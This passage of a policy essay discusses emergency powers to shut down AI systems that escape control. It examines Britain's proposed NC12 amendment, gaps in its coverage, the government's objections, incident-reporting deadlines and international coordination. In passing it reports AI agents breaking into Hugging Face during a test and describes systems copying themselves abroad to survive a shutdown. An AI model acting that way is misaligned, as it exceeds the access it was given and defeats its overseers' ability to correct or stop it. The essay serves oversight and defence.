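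Governments also need a plan in case an AI system starts to escape control. Emergency powers could matter a great deal for systems well short of superintelligence, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and governments can adopt them without believing that catastrophe is likely.

Before he introduced his ban, Sobel proposed such a power as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 other MPs from several parties backed it. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* contains the full text. It would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe three things:

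1. Somebody or something has compromised the security or operation of important computer networks.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the problem or contributed to it.
3. The problem is reasonably likely to cause or contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. The affected company could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and practise shutting down. These duties may be more valuable than the power itself, because an official who only starts looking for the right phone number during an emergency will probably act too late.

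The wording leaves a serious gap because an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the operators of essential services, have access to it. On a plain reading, the power wouldn't cover a system that its developer was still testing in private, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Miotti has said that the amendment would help if the government suspected someone of developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text only weakly supports his claim, because a minister would have to wait until a widely available system had compromised a network.

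The bill's ordinary duties would also miss many sites. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, they apply to a data centre that a company runs solely for its own use only if its equipment uses at least 10 megawatts. Each H100 and its share of the server use roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so a site just below that threshold could run more than 7,000 chips and reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about four days.

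The Commons considered NC12 in a debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government never endorsed it. In September the government also resisted a version from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays the government's main argument, that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available abroad or somebody built it elsewhere. A related weakness is British firms' dependence on foreign technology, and Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports calls to reduce that dependence.

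The government's argument is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but it does not justify having none. An attack may be running on British machines, and turning those off could protect a hospital or a power station even if copies survived abroad. The stronger objection is that a mistaken shutdown could harm hospitals and banks. Ministers could reduce that danger by stopping a single AI system where possible and leaving the rest of the data centre running.

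A minister can use such a power only after a warning. Another amendment in the June debate would have required Britain's cyber incident team to send technical details of serious AI incidents to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. California already requires the largest developers to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and otherwise within 15 days, which is a long time if the system can copy itself in minutes.

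A system that has copied itself to several countries can survive unless those countries all act at roughly the same time. MIRI's draft agreement would help with part of this. Its technical body could pause a monitored training run that showed worrying behaviour, and its director-general could tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council to agree. Outside such an agreement, governments would have to settle beforehand whom to call, what evidence to share and which facilities each would switch off. The alert channel between Washington and Beijing could serve this purpose. It could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because a country that suddenly shut down its data centres, or asked a rival to do so, might otherwise appear to be preparing for war.
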